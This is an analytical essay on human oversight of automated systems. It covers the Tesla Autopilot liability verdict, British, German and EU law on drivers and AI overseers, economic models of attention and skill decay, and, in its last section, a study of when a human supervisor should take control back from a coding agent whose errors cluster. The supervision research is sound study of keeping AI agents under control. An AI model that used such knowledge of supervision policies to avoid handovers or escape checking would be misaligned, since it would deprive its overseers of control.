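In August 2025 the jury put the harm at about $129 million. It found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla therefore owed about $43 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

In the liability models' terms, the driver's share of the harm was 67%, but with punitive damages Tesla owed nearly twice the total harm. A manufacturer that expected to pay that much after every such crash would have a stronger reason to prevent them than under full liability. Few cases reach a jury, though, so the expected payment per crash is much smaller.

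Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the verdict would lead manufacturers to abandon safety features for fear of punishment when drivers misuse them. It added that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers while enhancing safety for countless others", which is close to Peltzman's theory but more optimistic about the net effect. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

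The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July 2026 brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. On the jury's figures, that limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026.

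### Permission to look away in Britain and Germany

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* frees some people at the wheel from the duty to watch. Once an approved self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The law firm SHMA explains that the company responsible for how the car drives is the "authorised self-driving entity".

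The immunity ends when the car has signalled the user-in-charge to take over and the time allowed for responding has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, being unfit to drive, or tampering with the car to use the feature where it isn't approved. A user-in-charge who takes over is not guilty of an offence that results from the situation the car left them in, as long as they then drive as a careful and competent driver would.

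These sections concern only crimes, and none had come into force by August 2024. Under a separate act from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates crash victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers of highly automated cars to turn away from the traffic and the controls since 2017. They must remain alert enough to take over without delay when the car prompts them to. They must also take over when they notice, or obvious circumstances should have made them notice, that the car can no longer drive as intended.

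If a tyre bursts and the car issues no request to take over, a British user-in-charge who keeps reading would still have immunity from prosecution for how the car drives, while a German driver who did the same would probably have broken a legal duty. The German rule therefore requires some attention even from a driver who is allowed to look away. A driver absorbed in a film might well miss a problem that sets off no alarm. How strict the rule is in practice depends on what courts consider obvious.

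### Manufacturers and human overseers in the European Union

EU countries must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Bauer notes that the directive also requires companies to disclose evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The victim still has to show that the defect or link is likely.

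The directive divides liability differently from the Florida jury. If a defective product and a careless third party cause harm together, the manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink. On the facts of *Benavides*, a European court that found Autopilot defective could order Tesla to pay the victims the whole $129 million, and Tesla could then try to recover some of it from McGee. The directive provides only for compensation, not punitive damages. The manufacturer's liability can shrink if the victim was careless, so an inattentive driver injured in their own car could receive less.

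A claim against a careless user of AI, such as a hospital or an employer, still depends on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier to prove but dropped it on 11 February 2025. Bauer reports that nothing had replaced it as of September 2026.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies and does not compensate victims, but it addresses human attention unusually directly. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law had named a cognitive bias.

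Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do and does not specify how many outputs they must check. Somebody can know about automation bias and still accept bad advice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents involving AI agents reviewed the agents' actions less closely than those who didn't.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only the provider has a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. Psychologists have also traced over-reliance to people's motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose competent overseers, but not to make them aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the provider's duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI can require knowing what the right decision would have been. Dell'Acqua could build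 right answers into an experiment, but an employer who rejects an applicant seldom learns whether the applicant would have done the job well.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI embedded in products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the industry association Leaseurope.

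### Doctors who follow or override an AI

A doctor who uses an AI remains subject to ordinary negligence law, under which their care must meet the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. Following or overriding the AI does not by itself determine whether the doctor met that standard. A doctor may be negligent for accepting advice that a competent colleague would have questioned, or for dismissing a correct warning without good reason. If the software marked a tumour and the doctor dismissed the mark, the patient's lawyer may be able to produce the marked image as evidence.

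US courts often define reasonable care with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to an AI that finds tumours no human eye can see. A doctor cannot verify such a finding by looking, so the burden of doing so is in effect infinite and the doctor is arguably not negligent for failing to do it.

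The formula resembles the condition for chosen attention, and it too requires less care as AI improves. Suppose a second look at a scan that the AI has cleared takes $10 of a doctor's time and prevents a missed cancer once in 2,000 scans. Skipping the second look is negligent if a missed cancer does more than $20,000 of harm, which it surely does. If a better AI misses a tenth as many cancers, the threshold rises to $200,000. Traffic law, by contrast, requires a Level 2 driver to watch the road however reliable the car becomes.

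### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over what happened. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its maker.

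Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received probation.

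Htin describes the streaming as an example of the vigilance decrement. That is generous, because a person can decide not to put on a television show. Vigilance research is a much better excuse for someone who was trying to watch and missed a rare failure.

Htin's account of social workers is more persuasive. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override an algorithm's assessment of a family and a child comes to harm, and for any discrimination that results if they follow it. Htin concludes that a regulator who requires people to do a task they cannot do reliably is in effect requiring them to break the law. Htin proposes holding an organisation negligent if it gives people an oversight role without a suitable interface or training in how the system fails, and presuming that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it can show that it followed recognised standards.

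The reply to Elish is that someone has to be responsible for watching, and that people who pay for none of the harm have less reason to watch. The models of chosen attention support this. The threat of liability can keep a person off their phone but cannot stop their mind from wandering. A legal system can account for both by holding people responsible for their choices and manufacturers for lapses their designs make likely. The jury in *Benavides* did something like this when it assigned McGee two-thirds of the fault and Tesla the rest.

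### Does legal responsibility make people watch?

McGee knew that he was responsible for the car, but Autopilot repeatedly locked him out. One driver who crashed is weak evidence about drivers in general, but the people in the month-long driving studies were also legally responsible, and many of them ate, groomed or used their phones. Responsibility does not guarantee attention. The studies had no comparison group of drivers without legal responsibility, so they can't show whether drivers would have been more distracted if someone else had been liable.

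In the experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than people who did not. That accountability was social, and the accountable participants knew they would soon have to explain themselves. A driver may go for years without facing a claim, and insurance may pay for most of it. Comparing British drivers who use the same system before and after they gain immunity would be a more direct test of liability's effect.

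Responsibility also has little effect on people who don't expect the machine to fail. The court in *Benavides* noted a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. This gives some idea of how many drivers might see no reason to watch, though it doesn't measure the share of users who misjudge their own attention, which Obidzinski and Oytana had to assume.

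Manufacturers' responses are easier to observe. Tesla predicted that the verdict would discourage safety features, while an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the appeals court that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Neither effect is obvious so far. Since the verdict, Tesla has released a more capable version of its driving system and relaxed its monitoring of drivers, though it may be hoping to win the appeal.

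## How the formal models differ in their assumptions

A court or employer that wants people to watch an AI more closely needs some idea of why they stop watching. Economists' models of this differ on how much attention people give and whether the AI leads to better results than working alone. Most of these differences come from a handful of assumptions.

The table gives each one-period model a short name. "Chosen attention" and "slipping attention" are the two versions of Obidzinski and Oytana's model of an AI that hands some situations back to its user. "Overrated advice" is the model in Obidzinski and Oytana (2025). "Fixed check" is Dell'Acqua's model, "gradual thinking" is Boyacı and colleagues', "unequal stakes" is Chen and colleagues', and "shared authority" is Athey and colleagues'. "Delegate and check" is the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, and "paid checking" is Yin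 and colleagues'.

| Model | What the AI does | Is attention a choice? | When do people choose it? | Do they know their limits? | Does checking always find the error? | Who bears the loss? | What counts as success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen attention | Handles some situations | Yes | Before a handover | Yes | Only at full attention | User and manufacturer | Low harm and effort |
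| Slipping attention | Handles some situations | No, it falls by itself | – | Some do | Only at full attention | User and manufacturer | Low harm and few interventions |
| Overrated advice | Advises | Yes | After the advice | No, they overrate the AI | No | User and manufacturer | Low harm and effort |
| Fixed check | Advises | Yes | After the advice | Yes | Yes | Person deciding | Accuracy |
| Gradual thinking | Advises | Yes | After the advice | Yes | No | Person deciding | Accuracy, and benefit net of effort |
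| Unequal stakes | Advises | Yes | After the advice | Yes | No | Person deciding | Value of decisions, ignoring effort |
| Shared authority | Finds the best option or nothing | Yes | Before the AI's result | Yes | No | Worker and employer | Employer's payoff |
| Delegate and check | Does whole jobs | Yes | After, with no hint of errors | Yes | No | Worker and employer | Jobs done right, and each side's payoff |
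| Paid checking | Answers each task | Yes | After, with no hint of errors | Yes | No | Employer, though the worker loses a bonus | Low pay for a given effort |

### An AI that fails 1% of the time instead of 10%

In the models of chosen attention, slipping attention and shared authority, the human can tell when the AI has failed, because it hands the situation over or reports that it found nothing. In the other models, the AI fails by giving a wrong answer, which may look just like a right one.

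The next table applies this change to the numerical examples from earlier sections. It gives harm as a multiple of the harm the same person would cause alone. In the fixed-check and gradual-thinking examples, the AI's accuracy on its own rises from 90% to 99%. In the unequal-stakes example, the AI goes from missing 10% of severely ill patients to missing 1%. In the shared-authority example, the AI has the final say, and in the paid-checking example, the reward stays at 5 per correct answer.

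| Model | Attention at 10% | Attention at 1% | Outcome alone | Outcome at 10% | Outcome at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen attention | 0.47 | 0.08 | Harm 1.0 | Harm 2.8 | Harm 0.8 |
| Slipping attention | 0.45 | 0.41 | Harm 1.0 | Harm 3.0 | Harm 0.35 |
| Fixed check | Checks 32% of cases | Checks 3% | 0% wrong | 1.5% wrong | 0.2% wrong |
| Gradual thinking | Thinks about 32% of cases | Thinks about 3% | 10% wrong | 4.7% wrong | 0.5% wrong |
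| Unequal stakes | Effort 0.04 | None | Gain 0.36 | Gain 0.31 | Gain 0.30 |
| Shared authority | Effort 0.10 | Effort 0.01 | Payoff 0.90 | Payoff 0.91 | Payoff 0.99 |
| Paid checking | Effort 0.50 | Effort 0.05 | – | 5% wrong | 0.95% wrong |

In the delegate-and-check model, the improvement raises the share of jobs that a worker who never checks gets right from 90% to 99%, and cuts the most a worker could gain from checking a job from 0.85 to 0.085. In the overrated-advice model, effort falls in step with the failure rate the user perceives. A user who already believed that the AI failed only 1% of the time would not change their effort, because the improvement would only make that belief correct.

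Attention falls in every row, and the outcome improves in every row except the one for unequal stakes. The models differ more in how each outcome compares with acting alone.

### Tracing the disagreements

The fixed check and gradual thinking lead to the same amount of checking, but AI makes decisions worse in the fixed-check model and cuts errors by at least half in the gradual-thinking model. The difference comes from Dell'Acqua's assumption that a check is always right. If checks take slightly less effort and are right 98% of the time, the recruiter errs in 2% of cases alone, 2.1% with the first AI and 0.3% with the second. A researcher could choose between these versions by measuring how accurate people are without the AI on cases where they would normally accept its answer. In the experiments, recruiters and fact-checkers were far from perfect without AI.

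The same two models also predict different patterns in how long people spend on each case. With a fixed check, a person should either skip a case or examine it fully, so individual times should fall into two clusters. With gradual thinking, times should shrink smoothly as the AI becomes more confident. Average times can't distinguish these patterns, because a mixture of skipped and full checks also produces a smooth average. Distinguishing them requires many timed decisions by the same person.

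The models also differ on whether people see the AI's output before they decide how hard to work. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong consider a worker who has to decide in advance, like a student who chooses how quickly to proofread a translation before reading it. Suppose a finished job is worth 1, a half-finished one 0.5, and doing the whole job by hand takes an effort of 0.2. Without AI, the worker finishes every job, so average output is 1. Now suppose the worker has an AI that contributes nothing 10% of the time. If it can do half the job when it works, the worker does the other half, and average output is 0.95. If it can do the whole job, the worker does nothing, and average output drops to 0.90.

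The more capable AI lowers output here only because the worker can't react to a failure. Workers who saw the failure in time would do the job themselves, and output would stay at 1. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong prove that, in general, this kind of loss disappears when people can adjust after seeing the result. When they can't, a more capable AI lowers output if the benefit of extra work shrinks at an increasing rate, as it does near a ceiling on quality, and always raises output if the benefit shrinks at a decreasing rate.

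A researcher can test the timing assumption by comparing how long people spend on cases where the AI seems unsure with how long they spend on cases where it seems sure. The fact-checkers spent less time when the AI seemed sure, so they were reacting to what they saw. A driver whose car gives no sign of uncertainty can't adjust this way, so models in which people choose their effort in advance fit Level 2 driving better.

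Chosen and slipping attention give nearly the same harm at a 10% failure rate. At 1%, chosen attention is close to zero because there is almost nothing to gain from watching, while slipping attention levels off at about 0.4. That level results from the example's assumption that slipping attention falls in a straight line, whereas Obidzinski and Oytana assume only that it falls. A better way to tell them apart is to hold the AI's reliability fixed and change the penalty for mistakes, which should affect only chosen attention. The vigilance experiments suggest that a realistic model would need both kinds of inattention.

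Unequal stakes is the only model in which a tenfold drop in the AI's failures makes decisions slightly worse. When the AI misses 10% of severe patients, enough of them remain among the unflagged patients that the doctor still investigates a little, and so also finds about a tenth of the mildly ill patients who would benefit from treatment. When the AI misses only 1%, the doctor stops looking, as with the flawless AI described earlier. Overall accuracy could hide this loss, so a hospital would have to follow up the patients the AI did not flag and weight each mistake by its consequences.

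Whether this is a loss also depends on which payoff counts as success, and measurement can't settle that choice. For example, the doctor's benefit after subtracting effort rises from 0.27 to 0.30. In the shared authority model, the employer's payoff rises from 0.91 to 0.99 as the AI improves, but the worker does slightly worse than without the AI at either failure rate, because the AI keeps choosing the employer's favourite project.

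Researchers can more easily measure whether users know their limits. A researcher could ask reviewers what share of planted errors they expect to catch, then compare that with the share they catch. If reviewers catch far fewer than they expected, the models that assume sophisticated users would overestimate what liability or pay can achieve.

### When effort today builds skill for tomorrow

All of these models describe a single period, so they leave out any effect that not paying attention has on a person's later ability. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* drops the single-period assumption. In its model, a worker's skill, effort and help from the AI add up to a total input, and output rises with that total at a diminishing rate. Help from the AI therefore replaces effort one for one until the worker makes no effort.

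Skill then moves up and down a ladder. In each period, a worker's chance of climbing a rung rises with their effort, while their chance of slipping down one is fixed. In the long run, the share of workers on each rung settles at a steady level.

In a hypothetical example with two rungs, output is twice the square root of total input, and each unit of effort lowers the worker's payoff by 1, so workers add effort until total input reaches 1. A novice has a skill of 0 and an expert a skill of 3. Each month, a novice has a 1% chance of becoming an expert with no effort and a 21% chance with an effort of 1, while an expert has a 10% chance of becoming a novice again.

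Without AI, novices make an effort of 1, 68% of workers end up as experts, and average output is 2.99. If the AI contributes 1 unit of help, novices make no effort and almost never advance, so only 9% of workers end up as experts and average output falls to 2.18. It falls because there are far fewer experts, even though no novice produces less than before and each expert produces more. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Average output recovers only when the AI's help reaches about 2 units.

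The decline occurs when skill responds strongly to effort, compared with how strongly output responds to the AI's help, and skill also fades quickly enough. If the chance of advancing did not depend on effort, more help would always raise output. The paper also proves that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large, but this only establishes that extreme examples exist.

This model assumes that workers ignore how today's effort affects their future skill. Someone who expected a promotion for becoming an expert would practise more. The model also leaves out AI help that teaches. In a randomised trial that the paper cites, developers who learned a new Python library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later test than those who learned without it. But developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand kept their skills, so how people use the help matters as well as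 how much they use.

Skill also affects how well people can tell when the AI has failed. The earlier job is worth 1 and takes an effort of 0.2 to do by hand, so doing it is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI has failed exceeds 20%. If the AI fails 10% of the time, a worker who suspects a failure gains from doing the job by hand only if their judgement is right at least 69% of the time. If the AI fails 1% of the time, the threshold is 96%. Less skilled workers therefore have reason to ignore their doubts, and so they get less practice. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong show that the workforce can split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, but only if the ability to spot failures rises with skill.

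### Why a more reliable AI can require more practice

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose workers must take over when the AI fails. The firm chooses engagement, *h*, the share of the work it routes through workers instead of leaving to the AI. Workers are less productive than the AI, so engagement lowers output today, but it builds the skill the firm will need later.

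Skill erodes in proportion to γ(1 − h), since workers forget what they leave to the AI. It grows in proportion to φhf, where *f* is the AI's failure rate, because workers learn most from failures. The constants γ and φ set the speed of forgetting and learning. The two effects balance when

h = γ / (φf + γ)

With the paper's illustrative values (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), workers must be engaged in 86% of the work to maintain their skill when the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 98% when it fails 1% of the time. Workers get practice when the AI fails, so the firm has to create more practice for them if the AI is more reliable.

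The firm has less reason to do so, however. Workers need their fallback skill only when the AI fails, so a firm that expects fewer failures aims for less of it. In the paper's example, the AI currently fails 45% of the time. By the same formulas, a worker half as productive as the AI would have 61% engagement if the firm expected a failure rate of 35% in the next period, and none if it expected 30%. With failure rates of 10% or 1% in both periods, the firm would not engage the worker at all. The one-period models also predict falling attention, but in this model the loss comes later, when the AI fails and the worker has forgotten how to deal with it.

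A single employer invests most in its least skilled workers, because they gain the most from practice. If workers can leave for a job that teaches them more, firms have a reason to offer such jobs to skilled workers too. Singh and colleagues show that this competition can reverse who gets the most practice, and that a more capable AI can then raise engagement.

The prediction about reliability depends on how much people learn by checking AI work that turns out to be right. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the formula to several professions, using rough values from published studies. It implies that radiologists would have to work 92% of cases themselves if the AI fails 10% of the time, and that software developers would have to work 75% if it fails 30% of the time. If checking a correct output taught half as much as dealing with a failure, the figure for radiologists would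 drop to 67%, and would rise only to 69% if the failure rate fell to 1%. The required share stops rising with reliability only if both kinds of case teach equally well, but the rise can become too small to matter long before that.

Bauer argues that people learn little from checking correct output, citing an experiment in which inexperienced readers' correct ratings of mammograms fell from 80% to 20% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But that experiment measured whether people accepted bad advice, not what they learn by reviewing good advice. Bauer calls the rate at which people learn from checking correct output the most valuable number to estimate directly. Researchers could estimate it by varying the share of cases people handle without the AI over several months, then testing everyone unaided.

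Some evidence already suggests that unused skills fade. Both papers cite a study in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, and Bauer notes that other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the drop. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research in which airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If that holds more widely, people may lose the ability to judge an AI's work before they lose the ability to do the routine parts of it.

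*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people who delegate tasks to AI. Requiring them to practice by doing 20% of tasks without AI raised their long-run capability from 0.159 to 0.305, still below the 0.5 that the paper treats as resilient. Each further 10% of practice helped more than the last, so a small amount would achieve little.

### When to take back control

A person's skill changes over months, but how closely they need to watch an AI agent may change within an hour. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, study how closely to watch when failures come in clusters. In their model, each incident raises the rate of later ones, and this effect fades with time. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result may lead it into another mistake.

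When failures cluster, the average failure rate is a poor guide to how much attention an AI needs. Suppose an agent's steps fail 0.5% of the time after a good step and 50% of the time after a failed one. About 1% of all steps fail, but half of those failures immediately follow another. Someone who checked only the step after each known failure would examine about 1% of the steps and see half of the failures. If failures were independent, checking 1% of the steps would find only about 1% of them.

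The supervisor in the model can leave the agent to work alone or take over and direct the work with the AI's help. After taking over, the supervisor also chooses how much to check. Checking makes each incident less likely to lead to another but does not prevent new chains of incidents from starting. The supervisor gains from progress and final quality, and loses from running costs, checking, unpredictable results and a penalty for every handover, which discourages constant switching. The supervisor controls how urgently to switch, but the exact moment is random.

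No simple formula gives the best policy, so the researchers trained one by trial and error in a simulator. When the agent makes errors while working alone, the policy becomes more likely to hand control to the person. During a quiet period under human control, the person checks less and becomes more willing to hand the work back.

When the agent started in control, the policy scored −93.6 (higher is better), compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent in control throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in control throughout. With the agent in control at the start, the person had control 0.9% of the time at half the standard strength of clustering, 46% at the standard strength and 74% at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of the standard level cut the person's share of time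 in control from 76% to 14%. With a higher switching fee, whoever started in control kept it longer.

Yan and colleagues also looked for clustering of errors in real logs from 163 coding-agent sessions. A model that used the history of errors predicted the timing of later ones better than a model that ignored it. However, the test sessions contained only 52 incidents, and the researchers describe their error labels as provisional. The logs also don't show that human checking stops errors from leading to more errors, which is an assumption built into the simulator.

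The model also assumes that the supervisor notices each incident promptly and needs no time to work out what the agent has been doing. People watching a reliable system tend to notice problems late, and those who haven't been following its work usually need time to catch up. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection would let errors accumulate and could make steady supervision more valuable than taking over after a problem. To find out which is better for a particular agent, its users would need to measure how long errors go unnoticed and how long their effects last. If errors typically surface after most of the damage has spread, taking over after an incident will be too late to prevent it.
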